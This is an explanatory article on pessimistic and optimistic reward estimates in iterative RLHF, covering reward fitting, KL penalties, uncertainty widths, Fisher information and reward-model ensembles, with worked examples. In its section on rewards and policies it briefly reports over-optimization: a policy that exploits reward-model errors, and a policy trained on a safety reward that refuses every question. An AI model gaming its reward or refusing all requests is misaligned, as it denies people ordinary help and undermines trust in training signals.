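# Pessimistic policies and uninformative data in iterative RLHF

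## What happens in a labeling round, and what makes a policy pessimistic?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Companies use RLHF to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Iterative RLHF repeats this process several times, and the model trained in one round writes the answers that people compare in the next. Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers. A pessimistic policy has been trained to avoid answers whose quality is still uncertain from the comparisons so far.

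### The round, step by step

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y piece by piece, sampling each piece from learned probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield many responses, and the model defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over them. Before collecting feedback, developers train the model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the baseline for measuring how far later training moves the model.

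A labeling round then runs as follows.

1. Developers sample a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt.
3. An annotator picks the better response of each pair, and the result joins the dataset.
4. Developers refit a reward model, which gives any response a score, to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. They update the policy so that its responses score higher while it stays near π_ref, and the next round begins with the new policy.

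In the simplest version of step 2, the two responses differ only because the sampling is random. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sample each token from the five most likely candidates, because a choice between two identical responses would provide no information.

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe Anthropic and Meta as running such rounds about once a week. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own.

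Labeling takes more than one round because the first reward model learns from the first policy's responses, most of which are mediocre. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the policy improves until it writes responses better than nearly anything in the data, and the reward model's scores for those responses drift away from what people prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic trained the best policy it could, then used it to collect new comparisons that corrected the reward model at high scores. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing this loop with open models, adds that fresh data helps explore more of the space of prompts and responses.

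### From comparisons to a reward

Step 4 needs a link between choices and scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

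Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. The model is a simplification because it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also covers a more general model that gives each pair of responses its own probability, without assuming an underlying reward.

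The fit is by maximum likelihood: developers look for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. Writing y₊ for the chosen response and y₋ for the rejected one, they minimize

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

summed over the dataset. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it has the two the wrong way round by 2 points, the pair adds 2.13.

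Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Adding any number c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves each predicted choice the same, so we can't tell from any number of comparisons whether two answers are both excellent or both terrible. Theorists remove this ambiguity by choosing a calibration policy, π_cal, and setting its average reward to zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts that average from the value of every policy, which cancels c(x). If π_cal is the reference policy, a reward of 0.5 means half a point better than the reference policy's average answer.

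### From a reward to a policy

The obvious next move would be to train the policy for the highest score and nothing else. Xiong and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong: a policy that maximizes a "safety reward" tends to refuse every question. Reward models also contain errors, and a policy under strong pressure finds them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the result over-optimization: the model learns too much from a given reward and does worse outside the training data. So developers add a penalty for leaving the reference policy. They maximize

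J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π gives, and it is zero when the two policies coincide. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

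with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Training by gradient steps only approximates it, but the formula is the easiest way to see what the penalty does.

Adding a constant c(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the choice of zero point doesn't affect which policy is best. A response that π_ref never gives keeps probability zero whatever its reward. For other responses, β sets how much extra reward makes up for being rare under π_ref. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref, and one has a reward 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.02, it becomes 148 times as likely. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as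 the best values reported for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. A response that π_ref gives a million times less often than another needs a reward 1.4 points higher to become equally likely at β = 0.1, and 0.28 points higher at β = 0.02.

Rearranging the solution gives the reward as r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. The Z terms cancel in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the likelihood above and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model.

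### How uncertain is a reward?

The fitted reward is an estimate, and it is better for some responses than for others. To make that precise, theorists usually assume that the reward is linear: r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt and response into a list of d numerical features and θ holds the unknown weights. A comparison then bears on θ only through the difference between the two responses' features, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Xiong and colleagues collect the past differences in a matrix,

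Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. For a new pair with difference z, the uncertainty width is

Γ = sqrt(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

For two candidate weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, the sum of their squared disagreements over all past pairs, plus a small term from λ, equals (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ Σ (θ₁ − θ₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their disagreement on the new pair is at most Γ times the square root of this total. So when the width Γ is small, any two reward models that fit the old comparisons about equally well must nearly agree on the new pair, but when it is large, they may differ a lot.

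Suppose there are two features, the amount of detail in an answer and whether it asks a clarifying question. Set λ = 1, and let annotators judge 99 pairs whose answers differ by one unit of detail and not at all in the second feature. Σ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the width is 0.1 for a difference in detail and 1 for a clarifying question. A hundredth comparison about detail would barely reduce the width for detail, while a single comparison about clarifying questions would cut that width from 1 to 0.71. In the linear model, the width depends on which pairs are compared, not on the annotators' verdicts.

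A single response has a width too, but only relative to something, since rewards are differences. Xiong and colleagues take z as the gap between the response's features and a reference vector, typically the average features of the reference policy's responses. Three rewards follow, with r̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate and c for a positive multiplier:

- pessimistic: r̂ − cΓ, a lower confidence bound
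- plain: r̂
- optimistic: r̂ + cΓ, an upper confidence bound

If c is large enough, then with high probability the pessimistic reward is below the true reward for every response. In the linear setting, the c that Xiong and colleagues need grows with the square root of the number of features. It also grows as the possible reward gaps widen, because a comparison whose winner is nearly certain gives little information about the size of the gap.

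In the same example with c = 0.5, the detailed answer has an estimated reward of 0.5, the clarifying question has 0.6, and π_ref gives both equally often.

| Reward used in training | Detailed answer (Γ = 0.1) | Clarifying question (Γ = 1) | Odds in the trained policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.45 | 0.10 | 33 to 1 for the detailed answer |
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.7 to 1 for the question |
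| Optimistic | 0.55 | 1.10 | 245 to 1 for the question |

The three rows of the table use the same data and the same KL penalty but yield quite different policies. The KL penalty and pessimism are two kinds of caution that are easy to confuse. The KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref whatever the data contain, while pessimism depends on the data. When the comparisons come mostly from π_ref, though, the responses with large widths are largely the ones π_ref seldom gives, so pessimism also tends to keep the policy near π_ref.

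Γ has no closed formula for a neural network, so practitioners use rough measures instead. In one approach that Xiong and colleagues describe, they train five reward models separately and subtract a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from the mean score.

### One dataset, several rounds, or no rounds at all

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the main training schedules on 200,000 prompts. In offline RLHF, the initial policy generates all the responses, the reward model learns from that one dataset, and the policy trains against the reward model. In periodic RLHF, training happens in rounds. Each round in their version collects 400 batches of 64 comparisons (25,600 in total), retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data gathered so far, and uses the new policy to generate the next responses. In their online RLHF, both models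 take a small step after every batch of 64 comparisons. Other authors use "online" for both rounds and continuous updates. Many real projects are hybrids that start with an existing dataset and then add rounds, as Meta did.

Whether a fixed dataset suffices depends on its coverage, meaning how well it represents the responses a good policy would give. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures coverage, for reinforcement learning in general, by the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. If the best policy gives a certain kind of answer 20% of the time and that kind makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is at least 20. With comparison data, coverage again concerns differences, so Xiong and colleagues measure how wide Γ is for the difference between the best policy's average features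 and a reference policy's. Covering every possible response is infeasible because the number of responses grows exponentially with length.

The standard advice in reinforcement learning is pessimism for a fixed dataset and optimism for a learner that gathers its own data. Pessimism has a guarantee to offer in the first case: the data need to cover only what a good policy would do. For the second case theorists keep score by regret, the total shortfall of the policies used so far:

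Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], for t = 1 to T,

where J uses the true reward and π* is the policy that maximizes it. Regret in proportion to T means that the policies are not getting closer to the best one. If it grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds. Regret charges for experiments as well, since a policy that tries an uncertain answer pays at once if the answer is bad.

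When training repeats in rounds, each policy also determines what its successor can learn. Σ grows only along differences between responses that somebody compared, and the current policy wrote those responses. If both responses to a prompt have nearly the same features, z is close to zero and the comparison barely changes any width. Policies that stay close to the reference tend to produce such pairs. In 2022, Anthropic worried that RLHF makes a model's output less varied and so limits the diversity of the data it collects, and it deployed several snapshots of the model at once to compensate. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists exploration among the central challenges of online RLHF, since the comparisons come from the model's own training history and cover only part of the response space. This lack of variety doesn't matter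 in offline training, because no later model depends on the policy's responses. With repeated rounds, a cautious policy can protect current users from bad answers but leave the next reward model as uncertain as before.

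## Why do pessimistic policies produce comparisons that teach little?

A reward model learns little from comparisons between near-identical responses or comparisons with a predictable winner. A standard statistical formula covers both cases, so one can work out on paper how much the next reward model would learn from a cautious policy's comparisons.

### The value of a single comparison

Take the linear reward θ·φ again, and a pair of responses with feature difference z. The first response wins with probability p = σ(θ·z). Write v = 1 if it wins and v = 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the verdict is

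v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient with respect to θ comes out as (v − p)z. Each verdict pushes the weights along z, and the size of the push is the surprise, v − p. At the true weights the push averages zero, and its covariance is

F = p(1 − p) · zzᵀ.

Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information of the comparison. The inverse of the sum of F over a large dataset approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses Fisher information to choose which pairs to label.

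The factor zzᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference z. If two responses differ a tenth as much as another pair, their comparison carries a hundredth of the information, and a comparison with z = 0 carries none. Language models often produce near-duplicates. When Asghari and colleagues looked for the least informative pair among sixteen answers to a question about sentiment, they found "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

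The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the verdict. It peaks at 1/4 for an even match and falls quickly as the reward gap grows.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to equal one even match with the same z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 100 |

Suppose the gap is 6 and annotators judge the pair a hundred times. The chance that the better response wins all hundred judgments is 78%. With a gap of 7 it would be 91%, so seeing that result hardly helps distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 7. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess champion playing a beginner, a game that reveals little about the strength of either player.

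Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, reach the same factor by analyzing estimation error. The error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the predicted preference probability p divided by p(1 − p). An error of 0.1 percentage points in p produces an error of 0.004 in the reward difference when the responses are evenly matched, but 0.4 when their rewards differ by 6. The choice of opponent therefore matters. If one response always comes from a weak reference policy, the current policy's response keeps winning even when it is mediocre. Candidates with rewards of 5 and 6 would beat a reference response with reward 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons, and telling those rates apart takes many labels. If the two candidates are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

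A good pair has very different features and fairly similar rewards. Whether similar features or a large reward gap matters more depends on the scale of the rewards. Xiong and colleagues assume true rewards between 0 and 1, so p(1 − p) never drops below 0.197, which is close to its maximum of 0.25. They leave this factor out of Σ and account for it in the multiplier c, so c has to grow with the possible reward gaps. The example below also leaves the factor out of Σ, then shows what difference that makes.

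### Three responses

This is a constructed example with round numbers. A prompt has three possible responses, and the reward model uses two features:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0.9, 0)
- C = (0, 1)

A and B could be two wordings of the same direct explanation, and C a different kind of answer, such as a worked example. With λ = 1 and no comparisons yet, Σ is the identity matrix. The difference between A and C is z = (1, −1), so the width of C relative to A is √2, or about 1.41.

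A and B differ by (0.1, 0), so each comparison between them adds 0.01 to the first diagonal entry of Σ. After a hundred such comparisons, Σ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the width of C relative to A is sqrt(1/2 + 1) = 1.22. If the hundred labels compare A with C instead, the width is sqrt(2/201), or 0.10.

Comparisons of A with B don't change the second entry of Σ, so even a million of them would leave the width above 1. A single comparison of A with C reduces the width to 0.82.

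Including p(1 − p) changes the figures but not the pattern. If all three responses are equally good, every comparison has weight 1/4, and the two widths after a hundred labels are 1.34 and 0.20. If C is 6 points worse than A, even a hundred direct comparisons leave the width at 1.16, the same as after a single comparison between equally good responses.

### Which policy samples C?

Developers rarely choose the pairs by hand. The policy writes both responses, so the question is how often it writes C.

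Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. All three estimated rewards are equal, the KL coefficient β is 0.2 and the multiplier c is 0.5. Before any data, the widths relative to A are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.41 for C. The pessimistic reward of C is then 0.71 lower than that of A. Dividing by β gives 3.5, so the formula for the trained policy multiplies C's weight by e^(−3.5), about 1/34. The optimistic reward multiplies it by 34 instead. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives these three policies.

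| Reward used in training | Probability of A, B, C | Same response twice, per 100 pairs | A with B | C with A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.69, 0.31, 0.002 | 57 | 43 | 0.3 |
| Plain (passive sampling) | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 48.5 | 42 | 9.5 |
| Optimistic | 0.22, 0.16, 0.62 | 46 | 7 | 47 |

The last three columns assume that the policy draws the two responses in each pair independently. If C has probability q, exactly one of the two responses is C with probability 2q(1 − q).

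A round of 100 pairs from the pessimistic policy has about a 72% chance of containing no pair with C. If so, the width of C relative to A ends the round at about 1.30, barely below its starting value. The average round of passive sampling would reduce it to about 0.32, and the average optimistic round to 0.15. Optimism also wastes labels, since 38 of its 46 same-response pairs compare C with itself. Li and Yan prove lower bounds for some optimistic algorithms that get stuck in a related way, by comparing uncertain responses with each other.

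More data will shrink the penalty on C only if the comparisons include C, and the pessimistic policy produces such a comparison only about once every 300 pairs. Even unlimited comparisons of A with B would leave C's width at 1 and raise the policy's probability of choosing C only from 0.17% to 0.4%.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, prove an extreme version of this for a simpler problem, where a learner starts with some old data and repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. Their pessimistic learner always picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound. In their worst case, the best option has the fewest old observations, and each of the others gives the same reward every time. If the learner doesn't pick the best option on the first step, it never will, because the bounds of the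 other options never fall and the bound of the best option can't rise until it is tried. A language model samples at random, so C always keeps some probability, and the delay in the example is long but not permanent.

### The KL penalty does the same without any pessimism

The KL penalty, like the uncertainty penalty, also keeps C rare. Passive sampling uses no uncertainty penalty, but C still makes up only 5% of its responses. When all the estimated rewards are equal, no gain in reward offsets the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, which rarely gives C.

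The two causes are easier to separate if the reference policy instead gives each response a third of the time. The table shows the probability of C in all four cases, again at β = 0.2.

| Reference policy | No uncertainty penalty | With uncertainty penalty (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | 1.6% |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 5% | 0.17% |

Staying near a reference policy that seldom gives C makes C about 7 times less likely. The uncertainty penalty alone makes it 20 to 30 times less likely, and the two factors multiply.

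More comparisons of A with C would reduce only the uncertainty penalty. They wouldn't offset the KL penalty unless they showed that C is better.

A smaller β does not solve the problem by itself either. When estimated rewards are equal, the trained policy equals the reference policy at every positive β. A smaller β only magnifies the effect of differences in estimated reward, including mistaken ones. Suppose a few unlucky verdicts leave C's estimated reward 0.5 below the others. At β = 0.2 its probability drops to 0.4%, and at β = 0.02 to less than one in a trillion, so the mistake would practically never get corrected. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to show that a policy with no uncertainty penalty can miss the better of two responses for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

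*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also helps explain why the KL penalty gives no push toward C. It proves that the usual KL-penalized training objective has the same solution as finding the policy closest to the reference policy among all those that reach a certain average reward. That problem has no term for variety, so a policy can solve it while putting most of its probability on a small group of high-reward responses that the reference policy already gave. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, similarly describe passive sampling as staying in the region that the reference policy favors and missing better responses outside it.

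The KL penalty is probably a more common cause than an uncertainty penalty, which requires somebody to estimate widths first. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. A training run can therefore have the problem in the middle row of the earlier table even if its developers have never heard of pessimism.

One possible remedy is to let the reference point move. Asghari and colleagues penalize distance from a running average of the policy's own recent parameters, which limits each step but not how far the policy can move in total. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference policy throughout. They point out that when each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the small steps add up and the estimated rewards eventually dominate the final policy.

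But a policy can move far from its reference without becoming more varied. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four simulated labeling rounds with a small language model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round from a larger reward model that stood in for human annotators. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy's responses became less random, and its average score from the simulated annotators never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable setup restarted from the reference policy every round and trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. However, they caution that restarting limits how far the policy can improve. So letting the policy move further from the reference does not replace deliberately trying responses whose reward is uncertain.

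### Where the example is too simple

The example's biggest simplification is that it gives all three responses equal estimated rewards without specifying their true rewards, so C might be bad. If C's true reward is 1 point higher than the others, the best policy at β = 0.2 would give C 89% of the time, and the pessimistic policy loses a lot by giving it only 0.17% of the time. If it is 1 point lower, the best policy would give C 0.04% of the time. The pessimistic policy is then almost exactly right, while six out of ten responses from the optimistic policy are bad. Whether learning about C justifies the risk of bad responses depends on how likely C is to be good and on how many later rounds will use the information.

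Fisher information also treats every direction in the feature space as equally worth learning about. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) argues against this and designs its sampling so that errors shrink most in the directions where the training objective is most sensitive. By that standard, a precise measurement of the gap between two terrible responses is worth very little, since no sensible policy would give either. Lopsided pairs can still be useful, though. A hundred straight losses for C against A wouldn't show whether the gap is 6 or 7, but they would show that C isn't worth using. The lack of precision hurts when several good responses all beat the same weak opponent, because improving the policy then depends on how the good ones rank.

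The features in the example are known and fixed, but a real reward model learns its features, and they change with further training. Shen and colleagues use the output of the network's last layer before the score as φ. Other methods skip features and use disagreement between models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on parts of the data, works out the reward that each implies, and takes the lowest as the pessimistic reward. Asghari and colleagues attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to a shared reward model and measure how much the networks' predicted preferences vary.

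The claim that comparisons of A with B give no information about the second feature is exact only in the linear model. In a neural network with shared layers, the same parameters produce all three scores, so a verdict on A and B, two wordings of an explanation, can also change the score of C, a worked case. Sometimes that change would be real learning, for example if annotators like clear prose in either format, but it could also be unjustified.

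An experiment by Wolf and colleagues helps check how far the example generalizes. In one version, they trained the policy on a pessimistic reward, the lowest score from all the reward models fitted so far. With the larger of their two reward model sizes (160 million parameters rather than 70 million), this version improved substantially and came close to the results of pooling all the data by the fourth round, so pessimism did not prevent learning there. However, their KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so even small differences in estimated reward could move the policy far from its reference. They also compared the policies' scores, which can rise for many reasons, and did not directly measure how informative each round's pairs were.

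## When does pessimism help, and when does it slow later rounds?

Pessimism makes most sense when nobody will collect any more comparisons, because a developer with one fixed dataset can't check a doubtful reward estimate. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy is safe from overestimated rewards.

### The guarantee for a fixed dataset

Let r̃ = r̂ − cΓ be the pessimistic reward, and let π̃ be the policy that maximizes it under the KL penalty. Take any other policy π as a comparator. The gap between the two, measured with the true reward r*, has exactly three parts:

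J(π) − J(π̃) = E_π[r* − r̃] + E_π̃[r̃ − r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π̃).

The first part is how much r̃ underestimates the reward of the comparator's responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward of the trained policy's responses. The third part is never positive, so we can drop it from an upper bound.

The second part causes the trouble in ordinary RLHF. The policy and the errors in its reward come from the same data, and the policy favors the responses where the error points upward. Pessimism removes the problem. If c is large enough, r̃ lies below r* for every response with high probability, so the second part is at most zero whatever the policy writes. In the first part, the true reward is at most r̂ + cΓ, which equals r̃ + 2cΓ. Therefore

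J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ 2c · E_π[Γ].

The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the comparator's uncertainty width. The data can be uninformative about thousands of strange responses without changing the bound, as long as they cover the responses a good policy would write. With that coverage, the width falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

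In the earlier example, the detailed answer has a width of 0.1, the clarifying question has a width of 1, and c = 0.5. The pessimistic policy can fall short of a comparator that nearly always gives detailed answers by at most 0.1. The policy trained on the plain estimate asks the clarifying question 73% of the time. Its bound against the same comparator is 0.43, because it includes the policy's own average width of 0.76 as well as the comparator's. Against a comparator that nearly always asks clarifying questions, the pessimistic bound is 1.0, which is a weak guarantee. If clarifying questions are really the best answer, the pessimistic policy may miss most of their value.

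Xiong and colleagues also have a version that protects the reference policy. It penalizes the policy as a whole, using the width of the difference between its average features and the reference policy's average features, so the reference policy's own penalty is zero. Using the reference policy as the comparator then gives J(π_ref) − J(π̃) ≤ 0 with high probability, which means training doesn't end below the starting point even if the dataset covers almost nothing. The optimizer moves away from the reference policy only if the estimated gain exceeds the uncertainty.

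Penalizing each response separately loses this property. The reference policy's individual responses scatter around their average, so most have nonzero width, and the bound against the reference policy is small but positive. Xiong and colleagues still see a practical advantage in this version, because a developer can plug the penalized reward r̃ into an existing training algorithm.

They also build it into DPO, by adding Γ(y₊) − Γ(y₋) inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. When the annotator chose the more uncertain response of a pair, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so training shifts less probability toward that response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* points out that earlier pessimistic versions of DPO relied on knowing something about the policy that generated the dataset. One assumed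 that it was the reference policy. That assumption fails for public datasets with responses from many models, so the paper aims to avoid it.

All these guarantees assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, and Xiong and colleagues also assume that the features are known. When the reward model is a neural network, c and Γ have to be guessed.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

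Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the guess that many later papers adopted. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Only the last two are pessimistic. With the mean, a single model that badly overrates a response can still pull the policy toward it.

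A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the annotators, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In one test, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and the reward models picked the best (best-of-n sampling). The ensembles raised the final score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores led to over-optimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

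The second test used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training a policy against a reward in small steps. Pessimism reduced over-optimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. With a single reward model they needed β = 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. An uncertainty penalty can therefore let a policy move further from its reference, because it reduces the need for a KL penalty, which holds back good and bad responses alike.

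The variance rule looks different from the theorem, which subtracts a multiple of the width. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from another starting point. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution and let an adversary replace it with a gloomier one, at a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case for the policy is then

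r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This quantity approaches the ensemble mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the distribution is Gaussian, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Coste and colleagues had treated the weight on the variance as a free setting, but this derivation ties it to the KL coefficient. Using the same β for the adversary and the policy is a simplification, though, and Hahami and colleagues say the two need not be equal.

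Suppose four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the sample variance is 0.2.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −4.2 |

At β = 0.2 the two rules nearly agree. At β = 0.02 the variance rule gives an unjustified reward, far below the lowest of the five ensemble scores. The KL-penalized policy then divides the reward by β, so a penalty of 5 multiplies the response's probability by e^(−250), and in practice the policy never gives that response.

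Five models are also a small sample. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. They add that ensemble members can share failure modes, and if all five overrate the same response equally, the variance is zero and so is the penalty.

### Building pessimism into the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid estimating uncertainty at all. Their method, PET, starts from a reward model that they have already fitted to the comparisons. It then repeats three steps:

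1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model, and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy.
3. In the same adjustment, keep the loss on the recorded comparisons low.

Lowering a high score that the comparisons support makes the recorded choices less probable, so the loss in step 3 limits the reduction. The loss doesn't limit reductions to unsupported scores. Xu and colleagues prove, in a guarantee much like the one above, that the resulting policy nearly matches every best-of-n policy the dataset covers. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

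The PET experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with policies and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-64 sampling won 39.2% of these comparisons with the PET reward and 32.0% with the plain reward. The table gives the results for PPO, with each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

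| Reward used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| PET | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Without any KL penalty, the policy collapsed under the plain reward but not under the PET reward. But the best PET policy beat the ordinary KL-penalized policy by only 0.6 percentage points on this measure. PET's lead was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for KL-penalized PPO and 95.0% for DPO. Combining the two penalties did worse than using either alone, which fits the earlier calculation that their effects multiply.

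The KL divergence of 114 shows that a pessimistic policy need not stay close to its reference, so pessimism does not always lead to near-identical pairs in later rounds. Xu and colleagues limited their study to a fixed dataset, so they did not test whether comparisons from such a distant policy would do much to improve the next reward model. Coste and colleagues also limited their study to a fixed dataset, and asked at the end of their paper whether ensembles would help as much when the reward model is retrained on fresh data.

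### When the policy writes the next dataset

The theorem still holds after every labeling round, with Σ including all the comparisons so far. The bound against the best policy shrinks only if the new comparisons reduce the widths of the responses that the best policy would give, and the pessimistic policy rarely produces the responses it is most uncertain about. In the earlier example, about 72% of the pessimistic policy's rounds contained no comparison between C and another response. Such a round lowers the bound against a policy that favors C only from 1.41 to 1.30.

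The delay can last several rounds. If the estimated rewards stay equal, the chance of seeing no comparison involving C is about 46% over two rounds and about 16% over four. The first comparison between C and A cuts the width only to 0.79 and raises C's probability only to about 0.8%. The next round therefore contains one or two such comparisons on average, whereas passive sampling would have supplied nine or ten in the first round.

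A policy can do better than its guarantee, so a bound that stays high doesn't prove that learning is slow. But Sentenac and colleagues show that learning can be slow, at least in the simpler choice problem described earlier. In the worst case, the pessimistic learner's regret is at least 0.15·T/√m (or 0.07·T for very small m), where T is the number of choices and m is the number of old observations of the least-observed option. With m = 100, the learner loses an average of at least 0.015 per choice on a reward scale from 0 to 1, however large T gets. The optimistic learner's regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so its average loss goes to zero.

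They also measure regret against the policy that produced the old data, which can reverse the ranking in favor of the pessimistic learner. Suppose nine options have 1,000 old observations each and a tenth has only 10. The optimistic learner tends to choose the tenth option first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it could then lose about 0.3 relative to the old policy, compared with 0.03 for the pessimistic learner. A company that would deploy the new policy once and never update it should care about regret against the old policy.

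Their proposed algorithm switches between optimistic and pessimistic choices. At each step it computes a budget, roughly the reward it can risk without falling far below what pessimism would have achieved. If the budget is positive, it makes the optimistic choice, and otherwise the pessimistic one. A setting α controls how large the risk may be, with α = 0 giving pure pessimism. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments. The algorithm's regret stays close to that of the better learner on both measures, over both short and long horizons.

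The analogy with RLHF is loose, because their learner sees a reward after each choice and learns nothing about the options it didn't try, while a labeling round yields only comparisons. Still, they expect new data to start to matter once there is as much of it as old data, and Llama 2 had roughly reached that point. The last policy in any project is a special case, since no later reward model learns from its responses. Xiong and colleagues drop pessimism for repeated rounds and train the main agent of their online algorithm on the plain reward estimate.

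### What Anthropic saw in its weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) is an early report of the whole iterative RLHF loop with human annotators. The policies had up to 52 billion parameters. The helpfulness data came in three batches, the first mostly from models trained to imitate their own behavior under a helpful prompt, the second from best-of-n sampling against early reward models, and the third from RLHF policies updated weekly.

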